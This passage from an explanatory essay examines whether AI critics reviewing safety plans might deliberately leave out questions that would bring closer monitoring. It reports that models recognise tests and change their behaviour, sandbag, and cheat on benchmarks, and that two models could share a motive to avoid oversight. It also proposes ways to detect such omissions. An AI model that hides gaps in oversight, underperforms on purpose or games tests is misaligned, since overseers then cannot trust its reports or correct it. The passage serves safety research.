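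The companies exchanged results, so each learned little about what the other had decided not to study. In a fuller exchange, each company's team would use its own AI model to list the questions it would want answered before the other released a product. Each team would then mark which questions on the other's list its company already tests, which it has postponed and which it had never considered. The teams could later swap AI models and repeat the exercise to see whether their lists differed because of the people or the models.

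Companies have commercial reasons to avoid this. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests because of a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating, but had not completed, a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. Such a deal would again cover products rather than research plans. Rivals also have little to gain from raising a question that would embarrass both of them.

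### When a critic would rather not ask

An AI critic might notice a missing question and deliberately not report it. For example, a model that reviews the safety plan for its successor might not mention that the plan lacks a test that would lead to closer monitoring of both models. Bowkis and colleagues set this possibility aside. None of the trials above gives evidence that a critic did this, but none could easily have detected it.

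There is some reason to think an AI critic might deliberately leave out questions. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, the company's models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The Risk Report also says that a model could "sandbag", or perform below its ability during an assessment, either on instructions or by its own choice. One possible motive is to reduce the monitoring it faces. A poor result could therefore mean that the model can't do something or that it won't. A critic that wanted to underperform would only have to leave something off its list, without making a false statement.

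False claims are easier to catch than missing questions because people can check them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor compared each agent's description of its method with the actual code and rejected the description if it left out an important detail, such as how the agent had built its training data. The monitor could detect such omissions because it had the code, but there is no complete list of missing questions to compare a proposed list with.

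Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and others disguised a banned plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It says this may not be true of future models.

Every omission also has an innocent explanation. GiveWell's prompt told the models to cut 20 or 30 critiques to 15, so researchers expected them to drop some. Omissions by the health researchers in Kempner's survey were just as hard to detect.

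A second AI critic with different training helps if the first one's motive for leaving out a question came from its own training. But two models could share that motive without communicating. If both would prefer less monitoring, neither benefits from asking whether the monitoring is good enough. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement that nothing is missing is only modest evidence.

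People are unlikely to share this motive, and they can also make the AI critic explain its omissions. If a human rival has listed a question that the critic left out, the laboratory can ask why and check the reason it gives, such as that another test already covers the question. But this works only for questions that a person has thought of. The rivals also need to write their list before they consult the model, or they may copy its omissions.

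A laboratory could withhold questions from a critic to help detect whether the critic deliberately avoids a topic. Suppose an honest critic misses 40% of the withheld questions, and the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that a critic deliberately avoids questions about monitoring. If the critic misses one such question, the chance rises only to about 2.5%, because honest critics often miss questions too. If it misses five out of five, the chance rises to about 50%, since an honest critic would miss all five only about 1% of the time. The laboratory would still have to check that questions about monitoring weren't harder to find.

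A model that recognised the test could pass it by naming the withheld questions, yet still not mention missing questions in its ordinary work. GiveWell's accidental version would be harder to recognise, because the models were criticising real programs with real documents. A laboratory could do the same deliberately by removing a few known questions from a real plan before a routine review. Anthropic bases some of its tests on transcripts of real internal work to make them more realistic, but says it can't measure exactly how often models recognise them.

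Researchers could also test whether people would notice an AI critic that avoids a subject. They could train a model to avoid one, much as Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and mix it with ordinary critics. Teams that didn't know the subject would then try to identify the altered critic from the questions it proposed. Their success rate would help a laboratory judge how much to rely on such teams when it doesn't know whether any of its critics is avoiding a subject.
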